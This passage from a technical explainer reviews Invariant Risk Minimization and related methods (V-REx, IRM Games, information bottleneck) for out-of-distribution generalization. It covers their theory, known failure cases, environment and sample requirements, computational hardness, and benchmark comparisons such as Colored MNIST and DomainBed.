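The gradient in the second term measures how the error in one environment would change if we multiplied all the predictions by a number slightly above 1. If the gradient is zero in every environment, scaling the predictions up or down a little would not reduce the error in any of them. In Example 1, the penalty is nonzero because the pooled rule's predictions are about 1.5% too large for the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and about 0.8% too small for the one with $\sigma^2 = 20$.

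For a linear rule $aX_1 + bX_2$, the gradient is zero when

$$\sigma^2\big(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b\big) + b^2 = 0.$$

With one environment, the solutions form an ellipse, and the joint regression lies on it. With two environments that have different values of $\sigma^2$, both equations hold only if $b = 0$ and $a^2 = a$. The only solutions are then the causal rule ($a = 1$) and the rule that always predicts zero ($a = 0$), and minimizing the error term selects the causal rule.

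This argument assumes a very large $\lambda$. Near the causal rule the two ellipses nearly coincide, so a rule that gives $X_2$ some weight incurs only a small penalty. In this example, the rule that minimises IRMv1 still gives $X_2$ a weight of about 0.46 at $\lambda = 100$ and about 0.12 at $\lambda = 10{,}000$. The short sample program that Arjovsky and colleagues published weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error. The problem also remains non-convex, so training can reach different solutions depending on where it starts.

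For neural networks, IRMv1 is a weaker test than the original definition because it checks only whether rescaling the predictions would reduce the error. A predictor can pass this test without being invariant. For example, a representation that always outputs zero incurs no penalty, even when the average label is not zero. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the error term to rule out that case, but left open whether other non-invariant predictors could satisfy both terms.

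### The linear guarantee

Passing the test in the training environments would be of little use if the rule failed it elsewhere. The main theorem in the IRM paper, Theorem 9, gives conditions under which invariance carries over. It assumes that

$$Y = \gamma \cdot Z_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X = S(Z_1, Z_2),$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are lists of latent variables and $S$ is a fixed linear mixing. The noise averages zero and is independent of $Z_1$, but $Z_2$ may depend on both in any way, as an effect of $Y$ would. The learner sees only $X$, whose every entry may combine causes and effects. The theorem also requires that some linear formula recovers $Z_1$ from $X$.

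Let $d$ be the number of observed variables and $r$ the rank of the representation, which is the number of independent features it keeps. Suppose the representation elicits an invariant predictor in the training environments. If there are more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

of these environments, and they are different enough from one another, then the predictor is invariant in all the allowed environments. "Different enough" has a precise meaning, *linear general position*, under which each further environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions. Two random halves of one data set don't qualify, because they have the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that failures of the condition are exceptional, in the sense that the sets of covariance matrices that violate it have measure zero.

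The theorem covers cases that subset testing cannot handle, because it doesn't require any subset of $X$ to consist of causes. It also doesn't require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention. However, it can require many environments. With 10 observed variables and a representation of rank 5, it requires more than 7. With 1,000 variables and rank 10, it requires more than 1,090. Keeping more features lowers the requirement, but 1,000 variables still require more than 502 environments at rank 500.

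Arjovsky and colleagues tested the linear case on an enlarged version of Example 1 with ten causes and ten effects. They used three training environments and tried eight variations, some with a hidden variable that affected everything and some with scrambled inputs. IRM's weights were the most accurate in all eight, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ordinary training. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the true causes. With twenty observed variables, the theorem requires far more than three environments unless the representation keeps nearly all of the variables, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic.

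Arjovsky and his coauthors had no such theorem for nonlinear representations, the kind used on images. They hoped to show that each environment again removes one degree of freedom, but reported that they could neither state a suitable condition nor prove that it usually holds. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), added some results on nonlinear predictors and on the number of environments. It also stresses that generalizing to a new distribution is impossible without assumptions about the task. Other researchers later proved that IRM can fail in the nonlinear case.

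### Coloured digits

The best-known experiment in the IRM paper, Colored MNIST, does use a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues constructed it from the MNIST digits in three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip the label with a probability of 25%. The result is the label that the network has to predict.
3. Colour the digit red or green according to the final label, but with some probability use the other colour.

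Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three.

The label noise makes the task hard for ordinary training. Shape would otherwise determine the label completely, and a network could reach zero error without using colour. Because of the noise, a rule based on shape is right only 75% of the time in training, while one based on colour is right 85% of the time, so any method that minimises training error should rely more on colour. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, this is a structural failure. Arjovsky and colleagues expect ordinary training to do better on tasks where people label pictures by looking at them, if it has data from enough environments.

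The average accuracies over ten runs were:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Ordinary training did much worse than guessing in the test because the relationship between colour and label had reversed. IRM's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ordinary training's on the training data but almost 50 points higher in the test, where it was about 6 points below that of a network that never saw colour. IRM's test results varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points compared with 0.6 for ordinary training.

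Arjovsky and colleagues also checked invariance directly by measuring, in each of the three environments, how often the label was 1 at each level of the network's output. These frequencies varied less across environments for the IRM network than for the ordinary one, but they still differed where the IRM network's output was most extreme. The researchers suspect this is because few examples have such outputs.

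The experiment shows that IRMv1 can work with a nonlinear network and only two environments, in a task designed around a single, obvious spurious feature. However, Arjovsky and colleagues note that methods that match the features' distribution within each class could in principle do equally well on this task, because the mix of digits is the same in every environment.

### Holding other things constant

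IRM keeps the best final rule constant across environments. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, keep the size of the error constant instead. The simpler version of their method, V-REx, minimises

$$\sum_e R^e + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}(R^1, \dots, R^m),$$

where $m$ is the number of environments and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. On Colored MNIST, a colour rule is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while a shape rule is wrong 25% of the time in both. A large $\beta$ therefore favours shape, even though this raises the error in both environments. V-REx scored 68.7% in the test and worst-case training 22.3%. Krueger and colleagues mark some of the scores in this comparison as tuned on the test set, and in a stricter evaluation that they cite, no method reliably beat ordinary training.

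Equal errors are a good sign only if the task is equally hard everywhere, and in Example 1 it isn't. The error of the rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

$$\sigma^2\big[(1-a-b)^2 + (1-b)^2\big] + b^2,$$

which is the same in both environments only if $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. As $\beta$ grows, V-REx therefore approaches the rule that predicts $Y$ from its effect alone. Krueger and colleagues report that their method does poorly when the noise in $Y$ varies between environments, because it cannot tell unavoidable noise from a poor fit.

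V-REx does better than IRM when the mix of inputs also changes. It beat IRM every time on versions of Colored MNIST where certain digits or shades were more common in one training environment than in the other. Krueger and colleagues also tried 340 random settings for each level of imbalance. At some of the most severe levels, 2% to 24% of V-REx settings did better than guessing, while no IRM setting did.

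*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) keeps IRM's definition of an invariant predictor but changes how training searches for one. Each environment has its own final rule, and the model predicts with the average of these rules. Training adjusts the rules in turn, changing each to reduce the average's error in its own environment. It reaches a Nash equilibrium when no change to a single rule would reduce the error in that rule's environment. Because changing one rule can make the average equal any available rule, this happens only if the average is already the best rule for every environment. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria are exactly the invariant predictors for any class of final rules that is closed under addition and scaling, including neural networks of arbitrary depth with a standard type of unit.

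In Example 1, if the representation passes on both variables, the best average weight on $X_2$ is 0.91 for one environment and 0.95 for the other. Each environment adjusts its own weight to cancel the other's last change, so the two weights move further apart and never converge. If the representation passes on only $X_1$, the best average weight is 1 for both environments. Ahuja and colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than that of IRMv1 on several data sets, with much less variation between runs.

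Later work treats the IRMv1 penalty as a measure of how much the error changes when the final rule changes. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, identify it with *total variation*, a measure of a function's overall change that is used to remove noise from images. IRMv1 squares the slopes of the error, but Lai and Wang propose using their absolute values instead. In image processing, absolute values are better at preserving sharp edges, and Lai and Wang argue that they also help preserve invariant features.

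In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) replace the fixed $\lambda$ with a learned weight. They train the representation's parameters to reduce the total objective and a separate set of parameters for the weight to make the penalty as large as possible. This version did better than the fixed-weight one in most of their experiments. They say the fixed-weight version generally fails to perform well in unseen environments because the penalty is inflexible, which a learned weight addresses, and because the training environments are not diverse enough, which remains a problem.

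## How many environments does it take, and what goes wrong with fewer?

Theorem 9 of the IRM paper gives a number of environments that is enough for linear predictors, but it leaves open what happens below that number. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, answered this for a simple model of classification. The label $y$ is 1 or $-1$ with fixed probabilities, and two lists of latent features depend on it:

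$$z_c \sim \mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The *invariant features* $z_c$ have mean $\mu_c$ for one label and $-\mu_c$ for the other in every environment. The *environmental features* $z_e$ follow the same pattern, but each environment has its own $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. In the cow photographs, $z_c$ could describe the animal's shape and $z_e$ the background. The learner's input is only $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ is an unknown mixing function that loses no information. The training data are unlimited and record which environment each example came from.

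Let $m$ be the number of training environments and $d_e$ the number of environmental features. When the mixing and the representation are both linear, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that success depends on a threshold:

- If $m > d_e$, then outside exceptional cases every useful representation that satisfies IRM's condition ignores $z_e$. IRM selects the best rule that uses only the invariant features.
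- If $m \le d_e$ and the environments' means are linearly independent, some representations use environmental features, satisfy IRM's condition exactly and have a lower training error than the best invariant rule. IRM therefore selects a rule that relies on environmental features.

If there are 10 invariant features, 100 environmental features and 110 observed variables, meeting this threshold takes more than 100 environments, while Theorem 9 requires more than 111. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect far more environmental features than environments in complex data such as images.

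### A feature that only looks invariant

Suppose there are two training environments, A and B, with balanced labels. There is one invariant feature and two environmental features, each with variance 1. When $y = 1$, the invariant feature averages 0.5 in both environments, while the environmental features average $(1, 0)$ in A and $(0, 1)$ in B.

Each environmental feature fails IRM's test on its own, because it is informative in one environment and useless in the other. But consider their normalised sum,

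$$s = \frac{z_{e,1} + z_{e,2}}{\sqrt 2}.$$

When $y = 1$, $s$ averages $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, in both environments, and its variance is 1 in both. The best rule for predicting $y$ from $s$ is therefore the same in A and B, as IRM requires. The rule's error is also the same, so V-REx would not penalise it. Because $s$ and $y$ have the same joint distribution in both environments, no test that uses only these two variables could distinguish A from B.

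Now suppose the environmental features average $(-1, -1)$ in a test environment. The accuracies are:

| Features used | A and B | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 69% | 69% |
| Sum $s$ | 76% | 8% |
| Both, with the best training weights | 81% | 19% |

IRM selects the rule that uses both, because it has the lowest error of the rules that pass. Ordinary training of a linear classifier with the logistic loss would produce the same rule, since the two environmental features are symmetric in this example. Labeling the data as coming from A or B therefore gives IRM no advantage here.

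Adding a third training environment, C, with means $(-1, 0)$ shows that the sum is not invariant. In C, $s$ averages $-0.71$ when $y = 1$, instead of 0.71 as in A and B, so the rule learned from $s$ in A and B is right only 24% of the time. No other weighting of the two features is invariant either. Weights $p_1$ and $p_2$ would have to give the same mean in all three environments, so $p_1 = p_2 = -p_1$, which makes both weights zero. But a third environment with means $(2, -1)$ would not rule out $s$, because $s$ would still average 0.71. This is one of the exceptional cases that the theorem excludes.

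The threshold comes from counting the directions in which the means change. Between A and B, the means move along $(1, -1)$, so the mean of the sum, which points along $(1, 1)$, stays the same. In general, the differences between $m$ means span at most $m - 1$ independent directions. If the variances are equal, at least $d_e - m + 1$ independent directions never change, and a linear representation can use them all. With 100 environmental features and 10 environments, that leaves at least 91 directions. When the variances differ, the mean divided by the variance has to stay the same instead.

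Extra environments can reduce the damage even when there are too few to remove it. If the means of $m$ environments are at right angles and have length 1, the best feature that passes has a mean of $1/\sqrt m$, which falls from 0.71 with two environments to 0.5 with four and 0.45 with five. With five, a rule that uses only environmental features would do worse than the invariant feature in the example. But a rule that uses both would still have a lower training error than the invariant rule, so IRM would still choose it.

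### A relationship that never varies

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, find the same count as Rosenfeld and colleagues in a regression model. Each spurious feature is a multiple of the label plus noise, and the multiples can differ between environments. If $k$ of the $d$ dimensions are invariant, a sufficient condition for identifying them requires at least $d - k + 1$ environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. Fewer may be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler way.

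Zhou and colleagues also prove that if the multiples are the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant dimensions. In their model, all the environments then have the same distribution, so comparing them provides no information. For example, if 90% of cows stood on grass in every country, greenness would pass every test of invariance, even with photographs from a hundred more such countries.

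The size of the variation matters as well. Zhou and colleagues measure it with a number $\gamma$, the largest difference between environments in the average of a spurious feature. If the environments vary in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{m\,\gamma^2}.$$

Halving the variation therefore quadruples the data required. In tests on synthetic data, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly selected from 20% to 100%. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples increased that share from 70% to 100%.

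### A predictor that reverts outside training

Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that environments don't remove degrees of freedom one by one from a nonlinear representation, as IRM's inventors had hoped, and they support the claim by constructing a predictor. In the simplest version, where the environmental features have variance 1, the construction has four steps:

1. For each training environment and each label, draw a ball around the average of the environmental features. Give it radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, where $\epsilon$ is a number greater than 1.
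2. For inputs inside any ball, let the representation pass on only the invariant features.
3. For inputs outside all the balls, let it pass on both kinds of features.
4. Use the weights that ordinary training would choose for both kinds.

With 100 environmental features, a typical example lies about 10 from its average. If $\epsilon = 2$, each ball has a radius of about 14, and fewer than 4 in a million training examples fall outside. Inside the balls, the predictor matches the best invariant rule. Its IRM penalty is proportional to the square of the fraction outside, up to factors that grow much more slowly. On those few examples, the predictor behaves like the ordinary rule, which has a lower training error, so it can even achieve a lower value of the full objective than the invariant rule does.

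In a sufficiently different environment, almost every example falls outside the balls. With 10 training environments, the theorem guarantees this for all but 0.05% of examples if the new mean is at least 44 units from each training centre. Outside the balls, the predictor is identical to the ordinary rule. If the environmental features reverse their relationship to the label strongly enough, and the training environments were similar to one another, the predictor is wrong at least 97% of the time.

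Like the lookup table for adding three-digit numbers, this predictor is right on the inputs the objective covers. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM doesn't fundamentally improve on ordinary training in this setting, and extend the result to related methods, including V-REx. Training environments that covered the whole range of possible conditions would rule out the construction, but then ordinary training would probably work just as well.

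The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it, and a real network might not tend to draw balls around its training environments. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them.

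### Rules that pass IRMv1 but are not invariant

Kamath and colleagues found that even when the environments overlap completely, rules that are not invariant can pass IRMv1's weaker test and also have low error. Their example is a version of Colored MNIST with two bits of input. "Invariant Risk Minimization", which introduced IRMv1, had left open whether this could happen.

The label is 1 or $-1$. A shape bit disagrees with it 10% of the time in every environment, and a colour bit disagrees with it with probability $\beta$, which varies. Let $a$ be the prediction when both bits are 1, and $b$ the prediction when shape is 1 and colour is $-1$. Opposite inputs get opposite predictions. For squared error, IRMv1's penalty is zero in an environment when

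$$\big(0.9a^2 + 0.1b^2 - 0.9a + 0.1b\big) - \beta\,(a-b)\big(0.8(a+b) - 1\big) = 0.$$

Two environments with different values of $\beta$ force both parts to be zero. The second part is zero if $a = b$, so that the rule ignores colour, but also if $a + b = 1.25$. Setting the first part to zero as well leaves four solutions. One always predicts zero, and another is the invariant rule, with $a = b = 0.8$. The other two use colour, with $a$ and $b$ equal to 0.96 and 0.29 in either order. All four satisfy the equation for every $\beta$, so adding environments can't eliminate any of them.

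Kamath and colleagues trained at $\beta = 0.2$ and $0.25$ and tested at $0.9$, where colour usually points the wrong way. With unlimited data, the losses (half the mean squared error) are:

| Rule | $a$ | $b$ | Loss at 0.2 | Loss at 0.25 | Loss at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

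IRMv1 relies on colour more than ordinary training does, and strengthening the penalty makes this worse. Extra environments could still change which of the four solutions has the lowest average loss, but IRMv1 selects the invariant rule only if the average $\beta$ lies between about 0.29 and 0.71. All three rules in the table predict the label that shape suggests and are right 90% of the time, so the damage is to the model's confidence rather than its accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these probabilities, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training. With the probabilities from the original experiment, it did clearly better.

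Full IRM avoids the extra solutions, but when several rules are invariant it can still select one that does worse in new environments. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two predictors each satisfy IRM's condition in every environment, but no rule that combines them does. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between about $-0.17$ and $0.33$ and determines how often the second input is informative. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second predictor, whose loss rises to almost 0.5 in the worst environment, no better than always predicting zero. The training environments are varied enough to identify every invariant rule, but minimising the average training loss doesn't select the safest one.

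### When the invariant features determine the label

In Colored MNIST, colour adds information because the labels are noisy, whereas when people label photographs of cows, the label normally depends on the animal alone. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that this second case, which seems easier, creates a different problem for classifiers.

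Suppose an invariant feature and a spurious feature are each 0 or 1. The invariant feature always equals the label, and the spurious feature usually does. Consider a classifier that gives the invariant feature weight 1 and the spurious feature weight 0.5, and answers 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 0.75. It classifies all four possible inputs correctly, so it has zero error in every environment, however often the features agree, and satisfies IRM's condition. Even infinitely many environments of this kind wouldn't rule it out. But if the spurious feature later takes the value 2, the classifier gets examples whose invariant feature is 0 wrong, because their weighted sum is 1.

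Ahuja and colleagues prove that ordinary training and IRM both work in linear classification problems like this one if new combinations of features stay within the range of the training data. Both fail if the spurious features leave that range. If the invariant features can leave it too, no method can guarantee success. When there is a gap between the two classes, many boundaries separate the training data but classify points further out differently. Linear regression avoids this difficulty because numerical labels fix the slope of the line.

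Their remedy adds an *information bottleneck*. Among the rules that satisfy IRM's condition with a low enough error, it selects the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how much the output varies. If the two features in the example agree 90% of the time, a representation that keeps both has an entropy of about 1.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for either feature alone. Only the invariant feature achieves zero error on its own, so the bottleneck selects it.

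The bottleneck isn't enough without the invariance condition. If the label depends on two invariant features and some noise, a single spurious feature could predict it better than the two together and have lower entropy. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the bottleneck with the invariance condition works for linear problems, both when the invariant features determine the label and when they leave some uncertainty about it. In the first case, the proof assumes that the invariant features stay within their training range and that the spurious features depend on them linearly, with bounded noise. In the second, the proof still requires more than $2d$ sufficiently different environments for $d$ input variables.

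In practice the bottleneck penalises the variance of the output, because entropy is hard to minimise directly. On a synthetic task where the invariant features determine the label, IRM was wrong 45% of the time with three environments, and adding the bottleneck reduced this to 0%. With six environments, IRM with the bottleneck was wrong 43% of the time, while ordinary training with the bottleneck was wrong only 2% of the time. On a task where the invariant features leave some uncertainty about the label, every method was wrong 48% or 49% of the time with three environments. With six, the error fell to 14% for IRM and 19% for IRM with the bottleneck. A guarantee about the exact solution doesn't ensure that training with particular penalty weights will reach that solution.

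### How many examples

The results so far assume unlimited data, except for the experiments and Zhou and colleagues' bound on the number of examples. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples IRM and ordinary training need in two cases.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relationship between the whole input and the label does not. With unlimited data, both methods then reach the same solution, and the bounds on the number of examples they need are similar. IRM therefore has no advantage that would justify collecting separate environments.

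When the input includes effects of the label, or features that share a hidden cause with it, ordinary training remains biased however many examples it has. IRM can get close to the invariant rule for linear and polynomial models if there are enough environments. If the IRM penalty is allowed to be as large as $\epsilon$, the learned model's distance from that rule is at most proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, and the number of examples needed grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. Under these bounds, halving the distance takes sixteen times as many examples. The number of environments needed grows as $n^p$ for $n$ input dimensions and a model of degree $p$. For 10 dimensions, this is on the order of 100 environments for a quadratic model and 1,000 for a cubic one.

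Training has to tolerate small departures from invariance, because no useful rule is exactly invariant in a finite sample. Kamath and colleagues illustrated this with three two-bit environments in which the invariant rule satisfies IRMv1's condition exactly. When they changed the probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error, the only rule with zero penalty in all three environments was the one that always predicts zero. The penalty weight therefore has to rise with the amount of data, but slowly enough to avoid penalizing sampling error. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to set it.

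### Why three environments are sometimes enough

Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove in *Causal learning with the invariance principle* that a base environment and two auxiliary ones can identify an entire causal graph, however many variables it contains. Their assumptions differ from those behind a threshold that grows with the number of environmental features, so the results don't necessarily conflict. They assume that the learner observes the causal variables directly, no hidden variable affects two of them, causes never form a loop, and the mechanisms are invertible and the same in every environment. Only the noise distributions differ between environments, and the distribution of every noise term must change.

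Their method looks for a *sink*, a variable that doesn't cause any of the others:

1. In each environment, estimate how steeply the logarithm of the probability density changes with each variable.
2. Subtract the slopes in each auxiliary environment from those in the base environment. A term that depends only on the mechanisms is the same everywhere, so it cancels.
3. For each variable, divide one of the two differences by the other. If the variable is a sink, another factor that depends on the mechanisms cancels, and the ratio depends only on the sink's own noise.
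4. Choose a variable whose ratio is statistically independent of all the other variables. Put it last in the causal order, remove it and repeat.

The comparison uses the full distribution of every variable, whereas IRM compares only the best final rule. It also needs rich enough changes. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, shifting only the averages would not work, because each difference of slopes would be a constant and the ratios would be uninformative. In the two-feature example above, only the averages of the environmental features changed. This result also requires all the noise to shift, while invariant causal prediction needs the noise in $Y$ to stay the same.

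Montagna and Locatello attribute much of the reduction in the number of environments needed to the absence of causal loops. If the observed variables could be an arbitrary invertible mixture of the latent ones, the number of environments would have to grow with the number of variables. A photograph is closer to that case. They tested their method only on synthetic data, with 3,000 examples per environment. The estimated order ruled out about 10% of the true causal links with three variables and about 30% with twenty. Four methods that use a single environment did no better than a random order.

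Kamath and colleagues prove another theorem, in which two environments are enough. It applies when the inputs and labels can take only finitely many values and the probabilities vary *analytically* with some parameters, which means that their values in any small region determine their values everywhere. Almost any two training environments then identify all the rules that satisfy full IRM's condition across the whole family. Finitely many inputs can be grouped in only finitely many ways, and each grouping is unlikely to look invariant by coincidence. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the features are continuous, so there are infinitely many possible weightings, and some can match the training environments exactly. The theorem also relies on analyticity, and continuous variation isn't enough. Kamath and colleagues give a family that varies continuously but not analytically, in which even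 infinitely many training environments from one part of the range give the wrong set of invariant rules.

The number of environments needed therefore depends mainly on how many ways there are to combine the inputs and on whether the environments disturb every spurious direction.

### The cost of searching

Even when the data determine the invariant rule, there may be no practical way to compute it. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies linear regression with two environments and gives the learner the exact covariances, so there is no sampling error. The learner must decide whether any non-empty subset of the predictors has the same nonzero coefficients in both environments. It is easy to check one subset, but checking them all soon becomes impractical as the number of predictors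 grows.

Gu and colleagues prove that this question is *NP-hard*. A fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems for which computer scientists know of no fast method and widely believe none exists. The proof translates logical formulas into pairs of environments, so that finding an invariant subset means finding values that make the formula true. The problem remains hard even when the environments are varied enough to identify the answer. Unless that belief is wrong, no efficient method can guarantee even a reasonably accurate approximation of the invariant rule in every case.

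Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for data sampled from two environments, although their proof assumes that a related problem, finding a few informative variables among many, is hard. In their synthetic experiments, exhaustive search reached a given accuracy with up to 27 times fewer examples than the best efficient method they tried. Both hardness results concern the worst case, and real problems may have structure that makes the search easier.

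Gu and colleagues use such structure to avoid the full search. Their method adds a penalty to ordinary least squares for each predictor, and the penalty is larger if including that predictor can make the coefficients differ more between environments. A setting $k$ limits the size of the subsets used to calculate these penalties. If the relationships among the variables are simple enough, a small $k$ recovers the causal rule with a manageable amount of computation. In the worst case, $k$ has to equal the number of predictors, and the method is as slow as exhaustive search.

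## Does invariant training beat ordinary training on real data?

In most published comparisons on real data, invariant training does not beat ordinary training. The best-known comparison is DomainBed, a test suite for *domain generalization*, which means training on some environments and predicting well in unseen ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built it for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) because papers on the subject used different data sets, networks and tuning, which made their scores hard to compare. Both had helped invent IRM a year earlier.

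### DomainBed

DomainBed contains seven collections of labelled pictures, each with several environments. In PACS, for example, the environments are art, cartoons, photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. Each environment serves in turn as the test set, and the model trains on the others.

The first version compared nine methods, including ordinary training, IRM and worst-case training. Four others (DANN, C-DANN, CORAL and MMD) push the features towards the same distribution in every environment. Mixup trains on blends of examples from different environments, and MLDG simulates the move to a new environment during training.

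Most of these methods have settings, such as the weight of IRM's penalty, and a user has to choose them without knowing the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method that doesn't specify how to do this as incomplete. They compared three rules:

1. Set aside part of each training environment and keep the model that is most accurate on these held-out examples.
2. Leave out one training environment at a time, keep the settings that work best on the environments left out, and retrain on all of them.
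3. Keep the model that is most accurate on held-out examples from the test environment itself.

The third rule is an *oracle*. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept it as a valid benchmark, because it uses the test environment, but it gives an idea of how much a better choice of settings could gain. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times, which meant training 45,900 networks. Under the first rule, the average test accuracies were:

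| Data set | What differs between environments | Ordinary training | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How often colour agrees with the label | 52.0% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| PACS | Style of picture | 85.7% | 84.4% | 86.0% |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 67.5% | 66.6% | 68.6% |
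| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 47.2% | 47.9% | 46.4% |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 41.2% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Average | | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |

CORAL had the highest average of the nine methods, but it beat ordinary training by only 0.2 points. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than about a point under any of the three rules.

Most of IRM's deficit comes from DomainNet. On the other six data sets, IRM averages 71.1% and ordinary training 71.3%. Leaving out the two artificial MNIST sets instead gives averages of 62.5% and 63.8%. Later papers usually reprint slightly lower figures for these five data sets, 61.6% for IRM and 63.3% for ordinary training.

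Ordinary training also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite for four of the data sets. For example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They suspect the reasons are a larger network, careful tuning and heavy *data augmentation*, which alters training pictures at random by cropping, flipping or recolouring them. Methods outside the suite might improve with the same techniques.

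Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a way to remove features. For example, random recolouring makes colour a less reliable cue. If the designer happens to choose changes that cancel the spurious features, the model should do better in new environments, whatever the training objective. The designer is then using their own knowledge to remove spurious features, which IRM is meant to do by comparing environments.

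### Colored MNIST without the answers

IRM's inventors designed Colored MNIST to show its advantage, and whether that advantage appears in DomainBed depends on how the final model is chosen. These are the averages when each of the three environments takes a turn as the test:

| Data used to choose the model | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
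| A training environment left out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Held-out examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

In two of the three turns, the training data includes the reversed environment, where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. Colour then agrees with the label in at most half of the pooled examples, so even ordinary training should rely on shape. If both methods do about as well in these two turns as the greyscale network in the original experiment (73%), an average of 52% implies that they score about 10% when tested on the reversed environment, the same as a rule that uses only colour. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes the same pattern, with high accuracy in the two ordinary environments and poor accuracy in the reversed one.

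The first selection rule makes this outcome likely. When the two ordinary environments are the training data, a network that predicts from colour is right on 85% of held-out examples, while one that predicts perfectly from shape is right on only 75%. The selection rule therefore discards any network that has learned to ignore colour. It would choose an IRM run whose penalty is too weak to matter, because that run scores much higher on held-out examples.

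Leaving out an environment also leaves only one for training, because one of the three is already reserved for the test. IRM then has nothing to compare, so the tuning runs can't show which penalty weight would make it work.

With the oracle, IRM leads by almost 12 points. This is a clear win for an invariance method, but finding the right model requires knowing what the test environment looks like. This win also accounts for IRM's small lead in the oracle average over all seven data sets, 69.2% to 68.9%. On the other six, ordinary training is 1.8 points ahead even with the oracle.

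The choice of environments can matter more than the choice of method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* adds a fourth environment to Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst environment stayed far below the typical level when colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new environment, but the gap was much smaller when colour agreed only 20% of the time. The results differ because, with the reversed environment as the test, colour agrees with the label in 80% of the pooled training examples in the first case and about 63% in the second. Shape agrees in 75%, so it is the better cue only in the second case, where ordinary training can find it without a penalty.

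Choosing models by their accuracy on familiar data can also reduce accuracy on shifted data outside artificial tasks. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, studied eight large data sets on subjects such as flight delays, bank fraud and delivery times. Seven of the test sets came from a later period than the training data, and the eighth came from a different set of search queries. They increased the training data from 10,000 examples to as many as ten million. When they chose simple neural networks by their accuracy on data like the training data, adding examples beyond about a million improved accuracy on that kind of data but reduced it on the shifted test for several tasks. When they chose the networks by their accuracy on shifted data, accuracy on the shifted test generally held steady or improved. They did not test invariance methods, but any such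 method would also need a rule for choosing models.

### Named causes

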